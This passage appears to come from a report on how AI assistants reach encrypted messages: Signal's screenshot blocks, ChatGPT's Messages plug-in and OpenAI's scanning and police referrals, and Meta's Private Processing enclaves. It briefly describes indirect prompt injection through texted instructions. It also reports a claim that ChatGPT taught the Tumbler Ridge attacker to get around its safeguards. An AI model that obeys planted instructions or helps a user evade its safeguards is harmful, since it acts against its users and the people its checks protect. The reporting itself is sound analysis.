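Android was more difficult. On many manufacturers' phones, Signal can block screenshots but cannot detect when a user tries to take one. The attempt would fail with no explanation, and users might think their phones were broken. Signal therefore waits until it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, then turns on its screenshot block and notifies the user. If the user turns the block off, Signal does not repeat the prompt for 90 days. People who don't want to rely on detection can turn on the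 block themselves.

Whittaker acknowledges that these measures are incomplete. Signal cannot detect every assistant on every version of Android. Blocking screenshots does not stop an agent from reading files. Whittaker writes that developers still need tools against agents that use accessibility settings.

Signal's Mac app does not block screen capture, because Signal has not found a reliable way to prevent screenshots on macOS. The system lets an app protect itself from continuous screen recording, but most agents take single screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to add the app to Siri's Excluded Apps, but this does not restrict other companies' agents.

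Users also cannot protect messages on other people's devices. Signal's *Screen Security* warns that the setting affects only the user's own device. Suppose that one in ten Signal users has an assistant that can read their chats, and that this is equally likely for every member of a group. If someone is in a group with 20 other people, the chance that at least one of them has such an assistant is

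1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

The true share of users is unknown, but even if it were one in 50, the chance would be about a third. A user who follows all of Signal's advice can therefore still have most of their group chats read by an assistant.

All the screenshot blocks also depend on the operating system enforcing them. Windows hides Signal's window because Microsoft designed it to honor that kind of request, and Microsoft could change this in an update. jlund writes that Signal would stop supporting a platform that no longer let it protect its users. That would keep Signal's promise of privacy, but users on that platform would have to switch computers or messaging apps.

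### Whether an assistant makes encryption irrelevant

Whittaker argues that an agent needs access to almost everything on a device to be useful, and that an agent that reads messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy (The Next Web, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). She has made this argument repeatedly since at least November 2025, when she called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*).

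She and Udbhav Tiwari, who runs Signal's strategy and global affairs, presented the case that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference. They described Recall's database as a valuable target for attackers. They also argued that agents change an operating system's purpose from sharing a computer's resources among apps to pursuing goals of its own, under the control of the company that makes it.

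Signal has always based its promise of privacy on what outsiders can check. Its code is public, and researchers have verified its encryption mathematically. But these checks don't cover what Siri or Gemini does with a message after Signal has displayed it. Whittaker concludes that Signal can no longer guarantee privacy on its own.

This argument is strong, but it exaggerates in calling encryption irrelevant. Encryption still protects messages on the network and on the messaging company's servers, so an attacker who wanted to read a million people's chats would have to reach a million devices or the servers behind an assistant. An assistant that works entirely on the phone and keeps nothing gives such an attacker hardly anything new. The argument is much stronger when the assistant stores the messages or sends them to a server, because someone can then get a copy without going through the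 encrypted app.

Signal's users have always had to trust Apple, Google and Microsoft not to secretly copy their screens. Now that these companies openly offer screen reading, secret copying is harder for researchers to detect, because they have to distinguish it from the copying that users asked for. Whittaker reports that Signal's developers spent months reverse-engineering Android and iOS to learn how the assistants obtain data from apps, because the companies had documented it so poorly.

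### The case for letting assistants read the screen

Apple did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Signal's post, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

One answer is that users should decide. Recall is optional, Siri AI lets people exclude apps, and Gemini's connected apps are off until someone turns them on. People have always been free to show others a friend's message, and many will find it useful to have an assistant search years of chats for an address. Signal partly accepts this argument, since it lets users turn off its own blocks.

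Whether users have a real choice depends on the settings, though. Someone who turns on Device Assistance to set a timer has not really decided to let Gemini read their private messages. Gemini's screen context can also only be turned on for all apps or none. Apple's list of excluded apps is much better, and its arrival within six weeks of Siri AI suggests that such a control was not especially hard to build. Even good settings would give the other people in the conversation no choice.

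The companies can also point out that much of the processing happens on the device. Apple keeps the search index there, and Recall's database stays on the PC. This protects users because the company has no collection of messages to lose or hand over. jlund replies that local software is not automatically safe, since a model with the right permissions could scan a person's files to build an advertising profile. Local storage can also help a thief, an abusive partner or the police, any of whom may have the device.

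For requests that do leave the phone, Apple lets outside experts inspect its system. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that few consumers could examine the code themselves, but that publishing specifications at least helped others check Apple's claims (*Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*).

Accessibility may be the best argument for giving assistants broad access. A person who cannot see the screen could ask an assistant to describe a photo in a chat, and one who cannot type could ask it to write a reply. jlund admits that Signal's block on Windows may stop some screen readers and magnifiers from working, which is one reason Signal made the block easy to turn off.

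Whittaker objects to agents using accessibility settings, not to the settings themselves. But the two are hard to separate when a blind person uses an AI agent as a screen reader. An operating system could let that person approve one program for one app, and require the program to process the text on the device. Whittaker wants developers to have a simple way to opt their apps out of AI access altogether. Without exceptions, this opt-out could take a useful tool away from the people accessibility settings are meant for.

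### Comparison with a scanning system

Like other assistants, Siri AI and Gemini can read plaintext and judge what it is about, but they do so to answer the user's questions. Recall saves images of the screen, whatever they show, mainly so that the user can search them. Another program could examine those images later.

None of the three looks for material on behalf of a government, reports users to the police or blocks their messages. Siri AI and Gemini can send text to a company's servers, but this would become a reporting channel only if the company kept the text or sent the result to someone else.

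No law requires people to use these assistants, and users can turn off the features that read their screens. A messaging company has less freedom to refuse, since keeping an assistant out may mean giving up screenshots or compatibility with screen readers. People who send messages to an assistant's user have the least freedom, because they can be sure of keeping a message from the assistant only by not sending it.

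Apple and Google have shown that they can read other apps' screens, so they would find it harder to argue that Britain's planned filter for nude images could not work in encrypted apps. Signal's screenshot block would not protect the app from the filter, because a law requiring the operating system to check every picture could also require it to ignore the block.

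## ChatGPT's access to Apple Messages, and what AI companies store and report

Apple and Google can let their assistants read messages because they make the operating system. Other AI companies need the user's permission, but can then get much the same access. On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send messages in the Messages app on a Mac, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*. OpenAI already checks its users' conversations for signs of danger and sometimes contacts the police, so a message that ChatGPT reads may reach a company that has a way to report it.

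### How the plug-in reads messages

The Messages app keeps decrypted conversations in a database on the Mac. macOS normally stops other apps from opening it, so the user has to give ChatGPT several permissions. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists Full Disk Access, Accessibility and AppleScript, a language for automating other apps.

Full Disk Access is the broadest permission. It lets an app open every file on the computer, including the Mac's backups and data from Mail, Messages and Safari, according to Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*.

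The plug-in can read iMessages and ordinary text messages. OpenAI suggests using it to find birthdays and add them to a calendar, or to follow up on yesterday's conversations (MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026)). It can also analyse who the user talks to and what about, which is more revealing than drafting a text, as The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out.

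The plug-in works only with ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks, Work, and its programming agent, Codex. Any ChatGPT user whose Mac has an Apple chip can install it. Anthropic offered similar access before OpenAI did. *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes Anthropic's extension for its assistant, Claude, which the company's directory has listed since March. Both tools use existing features of macOS, so neither needed a special interface from Apple.

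Proton, which sells encrypted email and a rival AI assistant, objects that macOS does not limit ChatGPT to messages, so a later update could start reading the user's email or web history without asking for a new permission. OpenAI has not announced any such plan, but Apple's definition of Full Disk Access supports Proton's point. A permission that covered only Messages would remove much of this risk, but Apple would have to create it.

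Another risk is indirect prompt injection, in which someone texts the user instructions that ChatGPT mistakes for the user's own. Alexandersson (2026) warns in *ChatGPT vill läsa dina meddelanden efter dekryptering* that this could make the agent take actions the user never wanted. By default, the user has to approve each message before ChatGPT sends it. Users can give standing approval for a conversation, but OpenAI warns that this removes their last chance to review a message, according to iClarified (2026).

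### What leaves the Mac

OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, and that it does not index or automatically upload the user's message history. Chats in which ChatGPT has used messages stay on the Mac by default.

These assurances mostly cover storage. A model has to read a group chat to summarise it, and the models in Work and Codex are large and almost certainly run on OpenAI's servers. PhoneArena's *AI can now read your iMessages and reply on your behalf* criticises OpenAI for not specifying whether the analysis happens on the Mac or in its data centres. If it happens in the data centres, the text of the group chat leaves the Mac each time the user asks for a summary, even if OpenAI keeps no copy.

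OpenAI may also keep more than its statement to reporters suggests. It warns on its help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* that "messages and task context may be stored in the cloud", even when the work runs locally. "Messages" probably means what the user and ChatGPT write to each other, and the page does not mention the plug-in. But if someone asks ChatGPT what their sister said about the funeral, the answer is one of those messages, so what the sister wrote may be stored too. OpenAI could settle this by stating what its servers receive from a local chat and when they delete it.

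Users can also store a chat in the cloud. OpenAI then stores any Apple messages in it under the same rules as the rest of the chat, and may use them in ChatGPT's "memories", the facts it keeps about a user between chats.

A cloud chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, but may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. OpenAI says in *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* that disconnecting an app such as Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading more of its data, but does not delete chats that already used that data. The same presumably applies to Apple Messages.

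Proton says OpenAI may train its models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Apple sets stricter terms for people who use ChatGPT through its built-in extension. If they have not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may not train on their requests or store them unless the law requires it (Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*). The plug-in shows that an AI company can access the same Mac under its own terms rather than Apple's if the user agrees.

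### The people who never agreed

Only the owner of the Mac has to give permission. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, compares the plug-in to spyware and told Sataua that if he installed it, the people he messaged would never know. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, thinks the word is "a little too strong", because spyware takes information without the user's permission and the plug-in is off until the user turns it on. That distinction matters much less to the owner's friends than to the owner, because the friends gave no permission in either case.

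Esti Peshin argues in The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too* that the plug-in goes further than the screenshots friends could already pass on, because it can search a relationship's entire written record, while a screenshot shares one message that somebody chose. This is a good point, especially about old messages, because someone who wrote to a friend in 2019 could not have considered whether the friend would let an AI agent read the conversation seven years later.

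How much privacy the correspondents lose depends on what happens to their messages. If ChatGPT finds an address and OpenAI keeps nothing, they lose very little. If the user stores the chat in the cloud, the correspondents' messages sit in an account they can't see, and they can't delete the chat or opt out of training. Proton suggests that users ask their contacts first, but few people are likely to ask everyone they have texted over the years.

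Even the device's owner may not have deliberately given an AI assistant access to their messages. When Google connected Gemini to WhatsApp on Android in July 2025, it turned access on by default. Many users found out only through an email, according to CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*.

Agents that can work through several of a person's accounts are becoming common. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Some American users can let a Dot pay with a saved card after approving each purchase with their face or fingerprint (OpenAI's *Note de lansare*, 2026).

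Muse, Meta's agent, spread quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is roughly one person in 40. If Muse's users were spread evenly, the chance that someone with 50 correspondents in those countries was in touch with at least one of them would be

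1 − (39/40)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.72, or 72%

Many of those 10 million people may have stopped using Muse or may not let it read their messages. But senders can no longer safely assume that only people will read their private messages.

### Legal demands for a copy on a server

Police who want an iMessage usually need a device that holds it or a backup that Apple can open. If OpenAI has a copy, police can ask OpenAI for it instead. Walsh calls this a potential "side door" around encryption.

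OpenAI's published rules for government requests (OpenAI, 2026) require American police to get a warrant or its equivalent for the content of a chat. A subpoena or court order is enough for other information about a user. The request must identify the account and the period it covers. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days while they prepare their case, and then for another 90. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company requires an order under Irish law, and police elsewhere usually have to go through diplomatic or similar channels.

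In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without any of this if it believes doing so is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It tells users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids telling them or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger.

A warrant for a chat is about as hard to get as a warrant to search a phone, so the legal standard is not necessarily lower. But the police no longer need to find the Mac, seize it and get past its password. OpenAI's promise to notify "the user" does not cover other people whose messages are in the chat, and American law generally gives them no right to challenge a search of someone else's account.

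Proton also warns of secret national security demands. Under Section 702, an American surveillance law, the government can end up collecting an American's messages without an individual warrant. OpenAI could receive such a demand for chats on its servers, but it could not hand over a chat that existed only on a user's Mac.

In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data. Undercover agents had been talking to a suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned two prompts he had given ChatGPT. The agents used the text of those prompts to ask OpenAI for details of whoever had entered them, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with a known account. They apparently did not need OpenAI's answer to identify him. Investigators could try the same approach with a sentence from a private message that someone had shown an assistant.

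A court in a civil lawsuit can also order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train AI models, and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most personal accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data. Users with accounts covered by the order who deleted chats that summer could not count on OpenAI erasing them after 30 days.

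OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI said its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The court later made it give the newspaper's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed.

None of the users in the sample was a party to the case, and removing names is harder when people discuss their own lives. The plug-in did not exist when OpenAI saved these chats, but a similar order today could cover iMessages from other people, who would probably never learn of it. AI chats generally lack the legal privilege that protects a conversation with a lawyer, though some people have proposed one.

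### How OpenAI looks for danger

OpenAI examines what its users write without waiting for a warrant. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process. Automated systems first look for signs that someone is breaking the company's rules, using classifiers, reasoning models, lists of forbidden terms and hash matching. OpenAI has also built a classifier for new child abuse images, which it began offering free to approved organisations in November.

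When the systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation and look at the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case to colleagues for further investigation. OpenAI tells the police if a conversation suggests an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. If staff see signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may also notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, but it does not give them the conversation.

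This is the kind of server-side scanning that end-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from doing. A person talking to ChatGPT is at least writing to OpenAI, which publishes rules about what it will do with their words, but someone writing to a friend has had no such notice.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then killed herself, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

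OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. The Logic, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the messages included references to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert the police. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that the company decided not to because staff had not found "credible and imminent planning".

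O'Leary (2026) also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her. OpenAI then gave the police that account too. The ban had therefore not stopped her from using ChatGPT or alerted anyone else to her.

By then OpenAI had already made its rules for contacting the police more flexible, on the advice of experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Under the new rules, a user does not have to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI refers them to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the attacker's first account if it found that account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated alerts.

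In March, Solomon went further and asked OpenAI to review all the messages it had flagged in the past year and consider referring them to the police, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The review might have found another dangerous person, but it would also have meant judging people by a standard that did not exist when they wrote the messages.

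On 21 September British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, arguing that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. No court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma (2026), *B.C. sues OpenAI*), and the allegations have not yet gone to trial. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

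Later that week, Canadian officials reacted to an American journalist's report on some of the chats. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If so, OpenAI's failures went beyond its decision not to call the police.

OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. It would give less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs. It was working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it thought was under 18, even without such signs (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). OpenAI also disclosed making over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

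That is about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users, so referrals are very rare. But OpenAI gave no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no earlier figure for comparison. Without knowing how many conversations staff read and how many referrals involved a real threat, outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules are too strict or too lax. Regular reports are due from early 2027.

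The attack strongly supports having some way to warn the police, but it gives less support to a much lower threshold for reporting, because far more people write about violence than commit it. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution when the Canadian government threatened a new law. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever it stays silent but hardly ever when it reports an innocent person, it has a reason to report too much.

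### Whether OpenAI's checks cover a friend's messages

OpenAI's April policy, O'Leary's letter and the rules for government requests do not mention messages that an agent reads from other apps. The April policy covers "user content" and whole conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT quotes a friend's iMessage in a chat that reaches OpenAI's servers, the automated checks could plausibly apply to the quotation, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The documents also do not explain whether the checks apply to chats that stay on a Mac.

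If OpenAI checks the messages that ChatGPT reads, it may flag a user for something another person wrote. If a woman asks ChatGPT to summarise threats from her former partner, an alert might lead to help for her, or a hurried reviewer might mistake her for the person planning violence. If a teenager asks ChatGPT about a group chat in which a friend made a dark joke, OpenAI might examine the friend, who may never have used ChatGPT, and the reviewer would see only the messages that ChatGPT had read. OpenAI should state whether it checks such messages and whose name it would give the police.

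The plug-in has more of the five parts of a scanning system than Siri AI does. It can read plaintext, but only after the Mac's owner grants access. Although the user chooses what ChatGPT looks for, OpenAI decides what its safety systems look for. Those systems and the staff who review their alerts judge the content, and OpenAI can ban the user or contact the police. If OpenAI's checks cover messages from other apps, four of the five parts are already in place for any message that reaches its servers.

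The fifth part, a ban on refusing, is mostly missing. Nobody has to install the plug-in, and anyone who does can remove it. OpenAI has to report child abuse images it finds, but it still sets its own policy on referrals about violence. If British Columbia wins its lawsuit, other AI companies may conclude that they too have a legal duty to warn the police. That would not force anyone to use an assistant, but it would make it harder for an AI company to promise not to report what its assistant reads.

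## WhatsApp's Private Processing and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

OpenAI can check its users' chats because its servers receive them in readable form. Meta and Apple have each built a system that runs AI models in a data centre but is supposed to stop everyone, including the company, from reading what the models process. Meta's Private Processing produces WhatsApp's message summaries and writing suggestions. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run.

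### Why some requests go to a data centre

WhatsApp could avoid servers by building a small AI model into its app. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, acknowledges that this would make the app larger and that the model would run much better on expensive phones.

Fully homomorphic encryption would keep the messages encrypted on the server, but a 50-word summary would cost $250,000 at Zama's early 2025 price estimate. Secure multiparty computation splits the data among several servers, none of which holds a readable copy. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls such techniques expensive and esoteric.

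Meta and Apple use trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead. Meta's TEEs run on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. The AMD processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with keys that never leave the chip. Meta's administrators control the server that hosts the virtual machine, but they should see only ciphertext if they inspect the virtual machine's memory. The messages are in plaintext inside the virtual machine, so an ordinary AI model can process them.

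### The path of one summary request

Suppose Alice asks WhatsApp to summarise 50 unread messages in a group chat. Her phone has already decrypted them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes how WhatsApp then handles her request.

Alice's phone first gets an anonymous credential from Meta, a token that proves she is a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. She can use it only a limited number of times.

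The phone then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which can see Alice's internet address but cannot read her request. Meta receives the request without the address. The phone also gets some of its encryption keys from Fastly, because Meta could otherwise give Alice a unique key and recognise her by it.

Meta chooses a trusted execution environment (TEE) for each user without knowing who the user is, so an attacker who has broken into one machine cannot direct a particular user's messages to it. For some features, the phone then sends its encrypted data directly to the chosen machine over Meta's network, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta.

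Before sending any messages, the phone checks what software the TEE is running, a process called remote attestation. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public, and the AMD processor signs a report. In simplified form, the report is

R = Sign(m, H(K), n)

where m is a fingerprint of the software, K is the new public key, H(K) is its hash, and n is a random number that Alice's phone has just chosen. The processor signs with a secret key unique to that chip. The phone goes ahead only if all of the following are true:

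- AMD certified the chip that signed the report.
- The number n is the one the phone just sent, so nobody is replaying an old report.
- H(K) matches the key that the server is offering, so only this TEE can decrypt what the phone sends.
- The fingerprint m belongs to software in a public log.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log and signs each new entry. Meta promises to let researchers examine the programs the entries refer to. It also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, so that nobody can bring back one with a known flaw.

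If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the 50 messages so that only the TEE can read them. A program inside the TEE passes them to the language model, which may run in a second TEE after a similar check. The summary returns to Alice's phone encrypted.

The TEE then discards the messages. Its programs have no database and do not write messages to disk, and Meta has turned off a cache that would otherwise remain after the request ends. If Alice asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

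### Where Apple's design differs

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, ten months before Meta announced Private Processing. Both systems use relays and attestation, and both companies promise not to keep users' data. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use to repair servers, according to a company statement quoted by Gruber (2024).

Apple sends an AI request to its servers only when the phone cannot handle it. WhatsApp sends every AI request to Meta's servers, as The Verge noted in *Whatsapp is working on private ai chats in the cloud*. A WhatsApp user therefore depends on the server's protection for every AI request.

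Researchers can also see more of Apple's software than of Meta's. In statements quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised to publish every version of the software its servers use, including the code that starts them. Meta gives its programs to "eligible researchers" and keeps private its AI models and their system prompts (standing instructions).

Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the operating system and ran the data centres itself. Meta needs AMD's hardware to sign an attestation, but no independent chip maker provided a similar check on Apple. That changed in 2026, when Apple began running some requests on Google's servers with NVIDIA's help. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this as its first use of other companies' data centres.

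The security company Trail of Bits considered Apple's design far better than many existing ones. But in *PCC* (2024), the company cautioned that Apple could keep its promise to retain no user data only if it used the system to run models, not train them, because training a model on users' data means retaining some of it.

### What Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system

Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants reviewed the design, tested the infrastructure and read the code, according to CyberInsider (2026). Trail of Bits dated its report August 2025 and explained the main findings in a blog post in April 2026.

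Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor, and gave its reasons.

Several of the serious flaws would have let an attacker get past remote attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the TEE loaded some settings after the processor had computed the fingerprint m. A malicious Meta employee could have used one of these settings to load extra code at startup that copied every message to a secret server. Alice's phone would still have received the correct fingerprint and sent her messages. Meta now checks these settings and rejects dangerous ones.

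The fingerprint also omitted the tables an operating system uses to identify available hardware. An attacker who controlled the host server could have listed a fake device with permission to read the TEE's memory. In response, Meta wrote new startup software that includes the tables in the fingerprint.

Another flaw was that the attestation report did not contain the phone's random number n. Someone who broke into a TEE once and stole its keys could therefore have shown phones the same report indefinitely, from a fake server anywhere.

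The phone also relied on the processor firmware's report about its own security updates, which compromised firmware could have falsified. The phone now checks AMD's certificate.

Trail of Bits concluded that developers must either include an input in the fingerprint or treat it as potentially hostile. Attestation can confirm which program started, but the program may still do something harmful with data it receives later.

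The audit is good evidence that Meta took the problem seriously, since Meta paid outsiders to look for flaws and fixed the worst before launch. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that a second company, NCC Group, spent 115 working days on the summary service and confirmed from the source code that it did not store messages. NCC Group found another 21 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

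Neither audit can show that the current system is secure. Meta updates the base software about once a week, and in May 2026 it announced that Private Processing would also handle whole conversations with its chatbot. Trail of Bits blamed the flaws on the implementation, not on TEEs themselves, and expected other companies to repeat them.

### A weaker promise than end-to-end encryption

When Alice asks for a summary, a machine in Meta's data centre has the key to her request and the plaintext, and only the hardware and software prevent Meta's staff from reading them. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast this protection with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone.

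The ACLU's main worry is that Meta has physical access to the hardware. Researchers have extracted secret keys from several kinds of chip that were supposed to protect them. In one attack, Battering RAM, they used cheap equipment to read memory that AMD's technology should have kept encrypted. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could run a fake TEE on an ordinary computer, and phones would accept it as genuine. The random number n would not prevent this, because whoever held the key could sign a new report for every phone.

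Meta has made such attacks harder. It publishes a list of the machines it has authorised, which should stop an outsider from buying an AMD chip, extracting its key and posing as Meta. But an employee might have access to a machine on the list. Meta also acknowledges that the memory of its NVIDIA chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips when a model needs several. It relies partly on nobody currently selling equipment to intercept data on those links.

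Random assignment to machines offers some protection too, although less over time. Suppose that an attacker controls one machine in 1,000, that requests are spread evenly, and that Alice makes five a day. The chance that at least one of her requests reaches that machine within a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵ ≈ 0.84, or 84%

The attacker would still see only about one in 1,000 of her requests and could not choose which ones. But a group chat often contains enough names to identify the people in it.

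The ACLU also doubts that outsiders can check the software properly. Meta has promised to release source code for only some components, and compiled programs are harder to study than source code. Users can export a record of their own requests and the attestations, but only if they turn this feature on, which few are likely to do.

Meta replies that AI models on servers normally require the provider to see what users send. It wants people to use AI on their messages without that exposure, and presents Private Processing as an improvement when end-to-end encryption is impossible and a phone is not powerful enough. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues partly agree, considering secure hardware better than processing plaintext on an ordinary server but not a replacement for end-to-end encryption.

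Meta's argument is convincing for someone who already pastes group chats into ChatGPT, where OpenAI can read them. It is much weaker for someone who would otherwise have read the 50 messages themselves, because requesting a summary sends those messages to a server that would never have received them. A button inside WhatsApp will probably attract many people who would not have bothered to copy their messages into another app.

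dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a companion post to the ACLU article by the same author, argues that anyone who wants AI in a private chat should at least run it on their own device. That would be safer for everyone in the chat, though the summaries might be worse and owners of cheap phones might have to do without.

People in a WhatsApp chat can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops everyone in the conversation from using its messages for AI features. But by default, any member can turn the setting off again. EFF's *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025) explains that a group's administrator can prevent this by reserving control of the setting.

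### What a court order could obtain

Suppose the police serve Meta with a warrant for a summary Alice requested last month. If Private Processing works as designed, Meta has neither the summary nor a readable copy of the messages. Law professors Christakis and Swire point out that a company cannot be compelled to produce something that does not exist. An order like the one that made OpenAI preserve its users' deleted chats would not have helped the police either, because Meta would have had to change its software before it had anything to preserve.

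The police might still find the messages on Alice's phone or in a backup. If she had set her phone to record her requests, they could also find the summary on the phone.

Web searches also send data outside the TEE. When a user asks Meta's chatbot about something recent, the model may write a search query, which goes in plaintext to Meta and then to a search company. Each question can produce up to five 100-character queries. Meta does not link them to the user's identity, but a query containing a person's name and illness could be revealing on its own. A court could order either company to hand over any queries it had kept.

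A government could also order Meta to change the system so that it copied future messages. Such an order would resemble the British notice to Apple more than a warrant for stored data. Meta designed Private Processing so that tampering would either stop the service or be discoverable by the public. Phones would not use the altered software unless its fingerprint appeared in Cloudflare's log, and researchers could then ask to inspect the software.

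The log makes a secret change riskier but might not expose one. An entry shows that the software has changed, but not how. Because Meta releases new base software about once a week, one more entry would not look suspicious. To detect the change, researchers would have to obtain the program and find the code that copied messages. Meta may also withhold a program for about 90 days, and sometimes longer, if it contains a security fix that is still confidential. A government might try to use this delay to hide a change it had ordered.

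Users also have to trust Cloudflare. Meta describes the log as simple, not a Merkle tree. In a Merkle tree, a single short hash covers all the entries, which makes it easier to catch a log keeper showing different versions to different people. A government with power over both companies could order Cloudflare to sign a fingerprint and leave it out of the public log. A user who compared an exported record with the log might notice the discrepancy, because Cloudflare numbers its signatures.

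A government could also exploit the system prompts, which outsiders cannot read. It could force Meta to instruct its chatbot to put names or other private details into its web searches. The log would show that the instructions had changed but not what they were. But users can see the exact queries and turn web search off, so this would be a poor way to spy on them secretly.

A government could order Meta to extract a key from one of its chips, or order AMD to certify a false key. Neither method would change the log. Meta does not try to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers.

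Ordering a change to WhatsApp itself would probably be simpler. The app can read every message on the phone and also performs the attestation checks. An altered update could skip the checks or send messages somewhere else, and Cloudflare's log of server software would not reveal it. This danger existed before Private Processing and affects all of a user's messages, whereas a compromised TEE would expose only what people sent to the AI.

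Apple would find it harder to hide a change to its server software if it kept its promise to publish every version. But a government would have fewer companies to persuade, at least for requests that Apple handles on its own chips in its own data centres.

### Chats that the provider cannot check for abuse

A company that cannot read a conversation also cannot look for abuse in it. Summaries change little, because WhatsApp's encryption already keeps Meta from reading the messages. The concern is greater with Incognito Chat, which Meta announced on 13 May 2026 and which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with Meta's chatbot. Until then, Meta could read what people wrote to the chatbot, even inside WhatsApp.

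Christakis and Swire expect police and child protection groups to object. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account based on her conversations months before the attack, which Meta could not have done if she had used Incognito Chat.

Meta still applies some moderation to these chats. The model can refuse dangerous requests or direct a suicidal user to help, and classifiers inside the TEE can block a reply. Meta tries to hide even the amount of data sent to these classifiers from itself, so that it cannot infer their results. These checks may stop the chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, but they do not alert anyone if a user keeps asking.

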